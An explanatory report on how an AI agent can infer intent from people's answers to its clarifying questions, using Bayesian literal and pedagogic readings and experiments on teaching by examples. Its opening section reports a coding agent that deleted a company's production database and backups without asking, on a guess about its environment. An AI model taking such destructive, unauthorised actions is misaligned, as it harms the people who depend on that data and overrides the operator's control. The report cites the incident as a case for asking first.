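# Literal and pedagogic readings of human replies to an AI agent's questions

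## Two ways to read an answer to a question

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching files, writing code or running commands on a server. People rarely spell out everything it needs to know, so a careful agent asks questions. It then has to work out what to conclude from each answer, which the words alone don't determine. An answer such as "the database" can be the first true thing that came to a busy person's mind, or a considered reply from someone who expects the agent to conclude that nothing else matters. Researchers in cognitive science and robotics have studied what a learner gains by telling these two cases apart, and what it gets wrong when it mistakes one for the other.

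The *replier* is the person who answers, usually the agent's operator or user. The agent asks in order to learn the *intent*, which is what the replier wants or permits. To draw any conclusion from a reply, the agent needs a *replier model*, an assumption about how likely each reply is given the question and the intent. An agent that treats every file the operator didn't mention as free to delete has a replier model, even if its designers never wrote one down.

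An agent that misjudges what a person permits can do serious damage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent did not ask first, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, quotes its later account that it had guessed the deletion would stay inside a test environment. Asking first could prevent such mistakes, but only if the agent draws the right conclusion from the answer.

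### Bayes' rule for a reply

The standard way to update a belief on evidence is Bayes' rule. For a reply it takes this form:

$$P(\text{intent} \mid \text{question}, \text{reply}) \;\propto\; P(\text{intent}) \times P(\text{reply} \mid \text{question}, \text{intent})$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, the agent's belief in the intent before it asked. The second is the replier model. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent computes the product for every intent it considers possible, then divides each by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

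When all the priors are equal, only the second factor matters. Rosenthal (2008) calls this special case the Proportionality Principle in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* and illustrates it with two housemates. Alice and Betty are equally likely to be in the shower, but Alice always sings there and Betty sings only a quarter of the time. If somebody hears singing, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is Alice, a probability of 4/5. Either woman could have been singing, but the song is evidence for Alice because she was more likely to sing.

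A reply can be true under several intents and still favour one of them, because a replier with that intent would be more likely to give it. So two agents with the same prior who hear the same reply will end up with different beliefs if they model the replier differently.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies robots that learn a goal by watching a person act. It distinguishes a literal human, who just pursues the goal, from a pedagogic human, who acts so as to teach the goal to the robot. This report applies the same terms to answers. A *literal replier* gives a true answer without regard to what the agent will infer from the choice of answer. The *literal reading* of a reply is the belief an agent reaches by Bayes' rule if it assumes a literal replier. A *pedagogic replier* picks the answer that best leads an agent using the literal reading to the truth, and the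 *pedagogic reading* is the belief an agent reaches by Bayes' rule if it assumes a pedagogic replier. Some papers call an agent that uses the pedagogic reading "pragmatic".

These definitions build on each other. The pedagogic replier writes for a literal reader, and the pedagogic reader assumes the reply came from such a replier. More levels are possible, starting with a replier who anticipates the pedagogic reader, but most of the disagreement already appears at the first two.

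### An agent clearing storage

Suppose an agent has to clear space on a company's server and asks its operator, "What must I not delete?" The agent thinks the operator wants to protect either only the database (intent A) or both the database and the backups (intent B). It has no reason to favour either intent, so it gives each a prior of 1/2. The operator can reply "the database", "the backups" or "both".

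Under intent A, only one of these replies, "the database", is true. Under intent B, all three are true in that each names something the agent must not delete. "The database" is then incomplete but not false.

Take the literal replier first, and assume that this replier picks evenly among the true replies. With intent A the operator says "the database" with probability 1. With intent B the operator says it with probability 1/3. The agent hears "the database" and multiplies:

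$$A:\ \tfrac12 \times 1 = \tfrac12 \qquad\qquad B:\ \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$$

Dividing by the sum, 2/3, gives the literal reading, in which A has a probability of 3/4 and B has a probability of 1/4. Either of the other two replies would have proved B, since nobody with intent A could truthfully give them.

A pedagogic replier chooses each reply with probability proportional to the belief in the truth it would give a literal reader. If the truth is B, "the database" would leave that reader with a belief of only 1/4 in B, while "the backups" and "both" would each produce a belief of 1. These beliefs add up to 9/4, so the replies have probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. If the truth is A, "the database" is still the only true reply. An agent that assumes this replier and hears "the database" therefore weighs 1/2 × 1 for A against 1/2 × 1/9 for B, and gets a probability of 9/10 for A.

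| Reply | Probability under A (either replier) | Literal replier, under B | Literal reader's belief in B | Pedagogic replier, under B | Pedagogic reader's belief in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the database" | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| "the backups" | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 | 1 |
| "both" | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 | 1 |

The pedagogic operator is indifferent between "the backups" and "both" only because there are just two intents. Both intents protect the database, so the agent will leave it alone whatever the answer, and only needs to learn whether to protect the backups too. If a third intent protected only the backups, "both" would be the better answer.

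The literal reading is also easy to confuse with taking the words at face value. At face value, "the database" means only that the database is off limits, which the agent already knew, so A and B stay at 1/2 each. The literal reading raises A to 3/4, because an operator with intent B could have said other true things and didn't. Silence about the backups is evidence under both the literal and pedagogic readings, but it is stronger evidence when the agent assumes that the operator was trying to teach it something.

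The pedagogic replier chooses replies in proportion to the reader's belief rather than choosing the best reply every time. Milli and Dragan use the same rule in their basic model because people can't realistically be expected to always find the most informative signal. If an operator with intent B always gave the best answer, they would never say "the database", and a reader who counted on that would be certain of A on hearing those words.

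The agent's belief also approaches certainty if it keeps adding levels of reasoning. If the replier anticipates the pedagogic reader, and the reader takes that into account, the belief in A after "the database" rises from 9/10 to 21/22. Another round raises it to 45/46. Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others* (2012), do a similar calculation for a box with two buttons and a light. Bob presses both buttons and the light comes on, and an onlooker wants to know whether one button would have been enough. If Bob pressed at random, the hypothesis that the light needs both buttons has probability 1/3. If he knows the box and just wanted light, the probability is 1/2. If he was showing the onlooker how the box works, it is about 2/3 after one step of reasoning and 1 in the limit. The button press and the light are the same in all three cases, so the extra confidence comes entirely from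 an assumption about Bob and is justified if that assumption is right.

### Too strong and too weak

An agent can misread a reply by treating a literal replier as pedagogic, and so inferring too much, or by treating a pedagogic replier as literal, and so inferring too little.

Milli and Dragan introduce the two readings with an example in which a robot watches a person walk to a goal and tries to learn whether walking on grass is acceptable. The pavement is always acceptable. If grass is acceptable too, a literal walker is equally likely to take either route, whereas a pedagogic walker always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement, the probability that grass is forbidden is 2/3 under the literal reading and 1 under the pedagogic reading. If the walker was in fact literal and grass was acceptable, the walker chose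 the pavement at random, and a robot using the pedagogic reading is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

In the storage example, suppose operators with intent A and operators with intent B are equally common. If all of them are literal, about 25 of every hundred who answer "the database" want the backups kept. An agent with the pedagogic reading expects 10, so it will delete the backups too confidently, and will wrongly delete them two and a half times as often as it predicts. If instead all the operators are pedagogic and the agent reads literally, 10 in a hundred want the backups kept and the agent expects 25. It may leave files it could safely have removed, or ask a second question that the operator thought the first answer had settled.

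Neither error is visible in the conversation. The operator has answered truthfully and the agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the agent's belief is still off because the likelihood it used describes how a different kind of person would answer. How serious either error is depends on how bad it is to lose a backup compared with filling the disk.

### The rule behind the choice

The Monty Hall problem, a much older puzzle, shows that the way somebody chose an answer is part of the evidence. In the problem, named after the host of an American game show, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks Door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens Door 3 to show a goat and offers the contestant a switch to Door 2. On the usual assumptions, switching wins with probability 2/3, though most people think the two closed doors are now equally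 good.

The usual assumptions are that the host never opens the contestant's door, never reveals the car, and picks at random when he has two goats to choose from. He has to open Door 3 if the car is behind Door 2, but opens it only half the time if the car is behind Door 1. By Bayes' rule, the open door favours Door 2 over Door 1 by 2 to 1.

Rosenthal describes two variants of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestant sees the same goat behind the same door, but the host opens that door for different reasons. In "Monty Fall", the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens a door that happens to hide a goat. Switching then wins with probability 1/2. In "Monty Crawl", the host is tired and always opens the lowest-numbered door he can. If he opens Door 3, the car must be behind Door 2, so switching is certain to win.

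A further variant fits the storage example exactly. Let the host, when he has a choice, open Door 3 with some probability *p*. Rosenthal shows that switching then wins with probability 1/(1 + *p*). Now put the operator in the host's place. Under intent A the operator has only one true reply, just as the host has only one door to open when the car is behind Door 2. Under intent B the operator has a choice. Write *q* for the probability that an operator with intent B says "the database". After that reply,

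$$P(A \mid \text{"the database"}) = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

This gives the literal reading, 3/4, when *q* = 1/3, and the pedagogic reading, 9/10, when *q* = 1/9. For this reply, the two readings differ only in the value of *q*, which describes the operator.

The figure of 3/4 depends on the assumption that a literal replier chooses evenly among the true replies. This is a modelling convenience, and there are many other ways to be literal. An operator who always names the most important thing and stops there is also a literal replier, being truthful and giving no thought to what the agent will infer. But for this operator *q* is 1, so the belief in A stays at 1/2 and the agent learns nothing about the backups from the answer. If the agent doesn't know *q*, it can conclude only that the probability of A after "the database" is between 1/2 and 1, since *q* is between 0 and 1. The reply therefore never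 lowers the agent's belief in A, but may leave it unchanged.

In all these cases, it is a tempting mistake to strike out the hypotheses the evidence rules out and share the probability among the rest in their old proportions. *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, by Fallis and Lewis, traces this procedure to a popular educational video and points out that it leaves part of the evidence unused, since evidence can favour one surviving hypothesis over another without eliminating either. The paper recommends teaching people to ask how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Striking out does give the right answer when the host opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat, because the goat was equally likely under both remaining hypotheses. But somebody who used the procedure there without checking this would have been right by luck.

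### When an agent can ignore how the replier chose

Modelling a replier is a lot of work, and often nobody knows the relevant probabilities. So it would help to know when striking out is good enough. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), answer this in general terms. They compare a "naive" space, which lists only the ways the world might be, with a "sophisticated" space, which also lists what the informant might say in each case and how likely that is. Conditioning in the sophisticated space is always correct. Conditioning in the naive space is striking out, and it agrees with the correct answer under a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random. For replies the condition is that

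$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{intent}) = P(\text{reply} \mid \text{intent}')$$

for any two intents that the reply fits and that have a prior above zero. In words: the agent can ignore how the replier selected the reply only if the reply was equally likely under every intent that makes it true.

In the storage example, "the database" fits both intents and has probability 1 under A. Striking out is therefore correct only if the answer also has probability 1 under B, which means that an operator with intent B never mentions the backups, even when they matter. If operators with intent B sometimes say something else, striking out gives the wrong belief after "the database". Grünwald and Halpern find the same problem in the puzzle of the three prisoners, two of whom will die. One of the three asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die. They show that however the jailer chooses which name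 to give, striking out is wrong for at least one of the two names he might give.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds regardless of the replier's habits exactly when the possible observations don't overlap, meaning that no state of the world fits more than one of them. For an agent, a closed question meets this requirement. "Are the backups protected?" has one true answer under A, "no", and one under B, "yes". Literal and pedagogic operators both have to give that answer, since there is no other true reply to prefer, so the agent reaches the same belief under either reading.

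A question is closed in this sense if it leaves a truthful operator only one reply for each intent, whatever its grammar. Suppose the agent has overlooked a third intent, which protects only the most recent backup. An operator with that intent could defend answering "Are the backups protected?" with either "yes" or "no", so the choice of reply is open again. "List everything I must not delete" is phrased as an open question, but it leaves a truthful operator a single reply for each intent, provided the operator really does list everything. Whether people do that is a fact about repliers, so interpreting the list still requires a replier model. A closed question also settles only what it names, so a question about backups gives the operator no occasion to add "and the audit logs".

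Where possible replies do overlap, the condition can still hold. Suppose the agent knows that the operator protects exactly two of three folders, has no idea which two, and asks for the name of one. If the operator flips a fair coin to choose between the two protected folders, then after hearing "folder 1" the agent can rule out the pair that doesn't contain folder 1 and treat the remaining two pairs as equally likely. Grünwald and Halpern calculate that the condition holds for all three replies only if the operator names each protected folder with a probability of exactly one half, so it fails if the operator even slightly prefers the folder at the top of the screen.

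A more robust arrangement takes the selection away from the replier. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure in which chance picks one of several sensors, independently of the state of the world, and the sensor then reports which of several non-overlapping possibilities holds. Under this procedure, it is always correct to strike out the possibilities that the report rules out. If closed questions replace the sensors, the procedure describes an agent that picks a question without knowing anything about the operator's intent and gets a truthful answer to it. If the operator could choose which of the questions to answer, that choice would also carry information.

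An agent cannot tell from the replies alone whether it may ignore the selection. Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of frequencies among a finite set of observations is compatible with coarsening at random. They add that this compatibility may require some states of the world to have probability zero. In the storage example, if operators say "the database" on some days and "both" on others, the agent can go on striking out only if it was sure from the start that intent A never occurs, in which case it had no reason to ask. Later work has looked for safer updates when the selection rule is unknown. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for situations in which striking out gives the wrong answer and the correct calculation isn't available. To get a value for *q*, an agent needs data that record both what people said and what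 they meant.

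## Teachers who choose their examples

Psychologists who study teaching can get such data because they decide what the teacher has to teach. They give a volunteer a concept, ask for examples that would help somebody else learn it, and record what the volunteer picks. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled both the teacher and the learner and tested the model in three experiments. They call the teacher's part *pedagogical sampling*, in which someone who knows the concept chooses examples to raise the learner's belief in the correct concept. The teacher corresponds to a pedagogic replier, the concept to the intent, and the examples to the reply.

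### The pedagogical sampling equations

Write *h* for a concept the learner considers possible and *d* for the data the teacher shows. The model consists of two equations:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \;\propto\; P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The teacher favours data that would leave the learner with a strong belief in the true concept. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, using the probability that the teacher would choose those data as the likelihood.

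The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors data that produce more belief in the concept, and literal and pedagogic repliers differ only in its value. At α = 0 the teacher picks evenly among all the data that fit the concept, as a literal replier does. At α = 1 the teacher picks data in proportion to the belief they produce, like the pedagogic operator in the storage example. When the backups matter too, raising α to 2 would cut that operator's chance of saying only "the database" from 1/9 to 1/33. As α grows further, the teacher comes to use only the best data. Shafto and colleagues fixed α at 1 for all their results, though they suggest that a learner could estimate it from the data a particular person provides. They also give a reason for a teacher not to insist on the single best choice, which is that it is best only if the teacher knows exactly which concepts the learner is considering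 and how likely the learner finds each one.

Each equation uses the other's result, so the modeller solves them in repeated rounds. The modeller starts with a teacher who picks examples at random and works out what a learner would believe after each possible set of data. Putting those beliefs into the first equation gives a better teacher, and putting that teacher into the second gives a better-informed learner. The modeller repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. The equations generally have more than one solution, and the starting point determines which one this procedure reaches. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's choices resemble the outcome, not that people go through these rounds in their heads.

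Their smallest worked case is a "line game" that reduces to three cells in a row. The concept is an unbroken run of one, two or three cells, so there are six possible concepts. The teacher shows two cells and marks each as in or out of the concept. If the concept is the whole row, the teacher can show the first two cells, the last two, or the two ends. A learner who thinks the teacher chose at random would give the whole row a probability of 1/2 after seeing either adjacent pair, since a two-cell run fits just as well. After seeing the two ends, the learner would give it a probability of 1, since only the whole row contains both. With α = 1, the teacher chooses pairs in proportion to these beliefs, showing the ends half the time and each adjacent pair a quarter of the time.

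A learner who takes this into account now sees the first two cells marked as in. A teacher would show that pair with probability 1/3 if they meant the two-cell run and 1/4 if they meant the whole row, so the learner's belief in the shorter run rises from 1/2 to 4/7. This gain from one round of reasoning is modest, and it depends on the teacher and the learner considering the same six concepts.

### Weak and strong sampling

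What a learner can infer from a randomly chosen example depends on how it was drawn. In *weak sampling*, somebody draws an item from everything available, regardless of the concept, and labels it correctly. If there are *n* items, the probability of drawing that item is 1/*n* under every concept that fits its label. In *strong sampling*, somebody draws an item only from the members of the concept. Each member of a concept *h* has probability 1/|*h*|, where |*h*| is the number of members, so an example is stronger evidence for a small concept that contains it than for a large one.

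Suppose a folder holds 20 files, four of which are drafts, and an agent has to determine whether its user would let it delete only the drafts or all 20. If the user picks a deletable file at random and names a draft, the odds of "only the drafts" rise by a factor of 5, because the chance of naming that particular file is 1/4 if only drafts are deletable and 1/20 if all the files are. Three drafts in a row, drawn with replacement, would raise the odds by a factor of 125. But if somebody draws a file at random from the whole folder, it is a draft, and the user confirms that it can go, the odds don't change, because the chance of drawing that file is 1/20 under both hypotheses and the user would approve its deletion under either.

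The literal replier in the storage example used strong sampling, picking evenly among the true replies. In weak sampling, the replier doesn't choose the example and only labels it. Shafto and colleagues start their calculation from weak sampling when the teacher may show items outside the concept, and from strong sampling when the teacher may show only items inside it.

### The rectangle game

Their first experiment used a square board with a hidden rectangle. A teacher who can see the rectangle marks points inside it with green circles and points outside it with red crosses. A learner sees only the marked points and has to draw the rectangle. The model predicts that a teacher marking two inside points will usually put them in opposite corners, and that the learner will draw a tight rectangle around them. It also predicts that outside points will lie just beyond an edge, where they rule out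 as many larger rectangles as possible.

The participants were 73 undergraduates at the University of Louisville. Of these, 18 taught and then learned, 26 only learned, and 29 learned without a teacher to choose their points. The analysis focuses on trials with two points.

The 18 teachers did much as the model predicts. After adjusting for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners of the rectangle and 13% were elsewhere; an even scatter would have given 50% each. With the same adjustment, 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle, 3% in the middle band and none in the outer one. The outside percentages exclude two teachers who marked no outside points. Neither weak nor strong sampling predicts the preference for corners, since every inside point is an equally true example.

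Shafto and colleagues looked at where the two inside points fell within the rectangle each learner drew. If the rectangle is tight, the points are in its corners. Both groups who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew tight rectangles. In the third group, the points fell in the corners no more often than an even scatter would produce (p = 0.32).

The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes the third group as people who knew that no teacher had chosen their examples. In the experimenters' more specific account, these participants clicked on two places themselves to ask a teacher whether those points were inside the rectangle. This part of the experiment most resembles an agent asking a clarifying question, because a knowledgeable person answered but the learner decided what to ask about. They did not draw the tight rectangle, and they were right not to, since a learner who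 doesn't know where the rectangle is has no particular reason to click near a corner.

However, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of people's beliefs about the data from the effect of the data itself, because the groups saw different points. The first two groups saw preset patterns that a program had placed on the board, so no teacher had chosen them. The third group saw points wherever they had clicked. The experiment also measured how tightly people generalised, which is not the same as whether they found the right rectangle.

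The results for one inside and one outside point were mixed. Participants who had taught first put the inside point near a corner, as predicted. Those who had only learned did the opposite, and the third group did so more strongly. In this harder case, being told that a teacher is helpful was apparently not enough for people to work out what a helpful teacher would do. Practice as a teacher seems to have helped, and Shafto and colleagues suggest that people may remember which examples they would have used instead of working it out again.

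### When the learner picks the item

In 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum compared examples chosen by a teacher with examples chosen by a learner, keeping the final set the same. *Sampling assumptions* illustrates the comparison with a version in which the learner ends up with three blue circles, all of which the teacher has called "wugs". In one condition, the teacher picks all three. In the other, the teacher picks one, the learner picks two more, and the teacher confirms them. The learner must then decide whether "wug" means a blue circle or any circle. Adults and children were more likely to choose the narrower meaning when the teacher had picked all the examples.

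The original samples were small. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank give the original standardised effect size (the difference between conditions divided by the spread between people) as 1.49 for 14 adults, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 2.97, and 1.21 for 24 children. They ran five replications, four online and one in person. For the first, they recruited 294 adults, kept 195 after exclusions, and found an effect of 0.17, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they pooled all five replications, they found a difference, but it was smaller than in the original study.

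Lewis and Frank suggested that the first result may have been weak because the online teacher was only a line of first-person text, so participants might not have thought of a knowledgeable person picking the objects. In the second experiment, they added a picture of a teacher to make the role more obvious. They also cite earlier work finding that people's assumptions about sampling vary a lot. So the direction of the effect seems sound to me only in the pooled data, and its size is uncertain. Sensitivity to how examples are chosen probably starts early, since Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz report it in infants (*Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, 2010).

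For an agent that asks about an item of its own choosing, the mathematics is simple. The probability of the whole exchange splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{item}, \text{answer} \mid \text{intent}) = P(\text{item} \mid \text{agent's beliefs}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{item}, \text{intent})$$

The first factor doesn't depend on the intent, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and only the label is evidence of the intent, as with Grünwald and Halpern's randomly chosen sensors. If the agent asks "May I delete this draft?" and the user says yes, the agent has no grounds for thinking that the user had only drafts in mind. It might have such grounds if the user had brought up the draft unprompted.

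An agent that treats its own pick as the user's example will generalize too narrowly from the answer. The harm depends on the question, because this mistake makes the agent too cautious if it asked what it may delete, but leads it to think the user wants to keep little else if it asked "Must I keep this file?" If the user answers "yes, and the invoices too", the user chose to mention the invoices, so the agent needs a replier model for that part of the answer.

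### Line lengths and causal diagrams

Unlike the rectangle game, the second experiment by Shafto and colleagues separates what learners saw from what they believed about its source. The concept was a distribution of line lengths clustered around an average, and the lines were printed on 27 cards. Twenty-eight students at Berkeley each chose three cards to teach the distribution to someone else. Strong sampling predicts three medium lines, because those are the most common. The pedagogical model predicts one short, one medium and one long line, and nearly half of the teachers chose that combination. The pedagogical model fitted the full set of choices far better than strong sampling did (likelihood-ratio statistic of 69.04, p < 0.001).

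Another 84 people then saw three cards and rated how likely nine new lines were to belong to the category. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen and others saw random cards, and within each group the experimenters told half that a teacher had chosen them and half that chance had. People accepted a narrower range of lines when they believed in a teacher, whatever the true source (p < 0.005). The model also correctly predicted the order of the four conditions:

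| True source of the cards | What the learner believed | Range of lines accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Chance | Widest |
| Chance | Chance | Second widest |
| Teacher | Teacher | Third widest |
| Chance | Teacher | Narrowest |

The top and bottom rows show the two ways to misjudge a replier. In the bottom row, learners saw three randomly drawn cards, which tend to lie near the average, but believed a teacher had picked them to show the extent of the category. They therefore inferred too much from the absence of long and short lines. In the top row, learners thought a teacher's deliberately spread-out cards were drawn at random, so they believed the category extended even further.

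In the third experiment, 86 Louisville undergraduates had to teach or learn how three variables cause one another. A teacher could switch on one variable twice or two different variables once each, and the learner would see which others came on. Causes sometimes failed, and variables sometimes came on by themselves. The correlation between the teachers' choices and the model's predictions was 0.96 when two variables shared an effect, 0.94 when the variables formed a chain, and 0.97 when one variable caused both of the others.

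The learners' results were weaker. In most situations the data alone point to the right diagram, so Shafto and colleagues concentrated on four cases in which a teacher's intention should make the difference. Two had ambiguous data and two contained a surprising event. The 30 people who had taught first showed the predicted pattern in all four cases, while the 30 who had only learned showed it only in the two ambiguous ones. The remaining 26 believed that someone still trying to work out the system had chosen the switches. They should have shown no preference, but they rated the diagrams differently in one ambiguous case. This fits poorly with the paper's general statement that the control groups showed none of the predicted effects. Across the experiments, the model describes teachers better than it describes learners.

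Whether somebody is teaching may also affect the prior, which the two equations take as given. In an earlier study, *Prior expectations in pedagogical situations*, Shafto, Goodman and colleagues (2010) showed 24 students pairs of people who attributed an enzyme to different sets of animals, and asked which person they would rather hear from again. When the two were "teaching", students leaned towards the one with the more general fact, by 0.66 on a scale that ran to 10. When the two were "talking", they leaned the other way, by 0.56. The shifts are small, and the significance tests treat about 400 ratings per condition as independent, although they came from only a dozen students in each condition. If the effect is real, an agent that mistakes a passing remark for instruction will use the wrong prior as well as the wrong likelihood.

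### Where real teachers depart from the model

Teachers have few ways to be helpful when they are teaching rectangles or line lengths. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked online workers to teach regular expressions, which are closer to what a user might have to explain to a computer. A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of text strings, such as all strings of exactly five digits. The workers saw each rule in plain English and wrote as many matching and non-matching strings as they liked. The analysis covers 39 teachers and four rules.

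The teachers' non-matching strings were usually near misses, much like the points just outside the rectangle. Teachers also wrote matching strings and then edited them slightly so that they no longer matched, for instance by following "12345" with "1234". This pattern had not appeared in the rectangle game. Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that were at most two edits apart and found an average of 3.27 groups per teacher and rule, compared with about 5 expected by chance. A matching string came first in 102 groups and a non-matching one in 28. The order and pairing of the examples therefore carried information that a learner loses by treating them as an unordered set.

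The teachers also mislabelled 6.6% of their strings, and some gave only a single example. Ouyang and Frank's teacher model assigns zero probability to mislabelled strings, and they warn that such errors could be especially harmful to a learner who expects help. When the researchers showed the examples to other people, some thought of rules that the teachers had not guarded against, such as requiring the five digits to be in increasing order.

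They then compared two machine learners on the teachers' examples, one that assumed weak sampling and one that assumed a helpful teacher. To keep the calculation manageable, both learners considered only the four real rules and two similar but wrong alternatives for each. The learner that assumed a helpful teacher generally did better, in one setting raising the probability of the right rule from 0.25 to 0.8. It had no advantage at α = 1, the value in the 2014 experiments, but did better at higher values, which may mean that these teachers were more selective than the 2014 model assumes. The benefit of a pedagogic reading therefore depends on α, which the agent would have to estimate.

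Helpful teachers can only rule out the mistakes they expect. This problem of unanticipated rules came up again in a study by Aboody and colleagues, which *Sampling assumptions* describes. Twenty teachers gave examples of a rule to 200 learners, and only about half of the learners fully worked it out. When the researchers gave the pedagogical model the teachers' examples and let it consider 55 rules or fewer, it found the right rule for 75% of the sets of examples. With 95 rules, this fell to 55%. The researchers concluded that the learners were probably considering more rules than the teachers had in mind.

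In a recent Princeton study, *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the teacher's job harder in another way, by allowing only one example. They asked 151 people to teach three short patterns of orange and green beads by making one ten-bead necklace that contained all three. There are 1,024 possible necklaces and 220 possible sets of patterns. Every necklace fits more than one set, but some fit more sets than others. In one of the paper's illustrations, a necklace fits 13 wrong sets, while another necklace for the same patterns fits 46.

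Pedagogical sampling described the teachers' choices better than strong sampling did, but the teachers made simpler necklaces than the model and tended to lay out the patterns one after another from the left. To teach 00, 100 and 101, where the digits stand for two colours, people favoured 0010010100, which begins with the three patterns in order. The model preferred 1000000101. Teachers seem to count on learners reading from left to right, which the model leaves out. Adding a left-to-right preference to the model gave the best fit, while that preference alone, without any reasoning about the learner, fitted less well.

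Ham and colleagues then gave 295 learners a mixture of necklaces from people, from the pedagogical model and from strong sampling, without revealing which was which. Learners identified the most patterns from the human necklaces and the fewest from the strongly sampled ones. When they had to make new necklaces, the human examples still helped, but the model's examples were no better than the strongly sampled ones.

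The learners showed no sign of gaining from a pedagogic reading. On average they recovered 0.99 of the three patterns, while a simulated learner that assumed strong sampling, and so read the necklaces literally, recovered 1.17. In 30% of trials people named patterns that weren't in the necklace. Their better results with human examples are therefore evidence that people choose good examples, not that the learners had worked out why a teacher would choose them.

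## What a teacher leaves out

A learner can also draw conclusions from what a teacher doesn't show. *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested whether young children do this, using a toy made of coloured plastic pipes that did four things, none of them obvious. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a hidden button turned on a light, a small pad played notes, and two black tubes held mirrors that reversed the child's face. In the basic version, an adult showed a child only the squeak and then left the child to play.

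A child who assumed this lesson was complete would have little reason to look for the light, the notes or the mirrors. The child would be making an *exhaustive reading*, inferring that whatever a reply (or here a lesson) leaves out is not true.

### How a missing demonstration becomes evidence

Suppose a child starts out thinking the toy is equally likely to do one thing or several. A teacher who knows the toy and wants the child to know it too would show everything it does, because a partial lesson leaves more possibilities open and makes the child less confident in the right one. She would also demonstrate the working parts rather than the inert ones, because most parts do nothing and the child learns more from one that works. If the toy did several things, the child should have seen several. The child saw one, so the toy probably does only one thing. Bonawitz and colleagues derive this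 conclusion from the pedagogical sampling equations, and further rounds of the calculation only strengthen it.

The strength of the inference depends on *q*, here the probability that the adult would show just one function of a toy that has several. As with the operator who says "the database", the child's belief that there is nothing more to find is 1/(1 + *q*). The child can be certain if the adult never leaves anything out (*q* = 0), but the belief stays at 1/2 if the adult would have shown exactly one function in any case (*q* = 1). In that case, the child may still expect few functions because functions are rare, but the demonstration gives no further reason to expect this.

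### The toy experiments

The first experiment involved 85 children aged four to six (average 58 months) at a science museum. For 25 of them, the experimenter said she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak twice. Three comparison groups had 20 children each. In the interrupted group, the experimenter gave the same lesson but broke off immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In the accidental group, she said she had just found the toy, pulled the tube as if by mistake, acted surprised and repeated the action. In the baseline group, she only looked at the toy with the child. She then gave every child the same invitation to figure out how the toy worked.

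Each comparison removes a different reason to infer that the toy does only what was shown. An interrupted teacher may know the toy and want to teach it, but she would have shown one function before the interruption whether the toy had one or four. Someone who discovers the squeak by accident doesn't know what else the toy does, so she couldn't have shown it. The baseline group shows how much children explore without a demonstration.

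In the second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues asked whether the adult has to be teaching the child directly. Some psychologists had proposed that signals such as eye contact and the use of a child's name switch on a special way of learning. The equations instead predict that an onlooker who shares the pupil's beliefs can learn just as much from the lesson, including from its omissions, because the teacher chooses the lesson to suit those beliefs.

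The 64 children in this experiment were again between four and six, with an average age of 61 months, and were split into four groups of 16. One group got the direct lesson. A second watched from about two metres away as the experimenter gave the lesson to a different child, and a third watched her give it to their own parent. The fourth watched her play with the toy by herself, saying aloud that she liked to make it squeak. She knew the toy and acted on purpose, but she wasn't teaching anyone.

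| Experiment | What the child saw | What the inference lacks | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Share of play on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lesson | Nothing | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| 1 | Interrupted lesson | A chance to finish | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| 1 | Accidental squeak | Knowledge of the toy | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
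| 1 | No demonstration | Any evidence | 206 s | 6.15 | n/a | 1.15 |
| 2 | Lesson | Nothing | 70 s | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| 2 | Lesson to another child | Nothing except direct address | 105 s | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| 2 | Lesson to a parent | A pupil with similar beliefs | 84 s | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| 2 | Adult amusing herself | A wish to teach | 125 s | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

In the first experiment, the children who got the full lesson tried fewer kinds of action and found fewer of the other functions than the comparison groups taken together (p < 0.01 and p < 0.05). The difference in actions also appeared in the first minute of play, so it wasn't just because they stopped sooner. In the second experiment, children who overheard a lesson to another child explored much as the taught children did, while those who watched their parent or the solitary adult explored more widely. The four groups did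 not differ reliably in how long they played.

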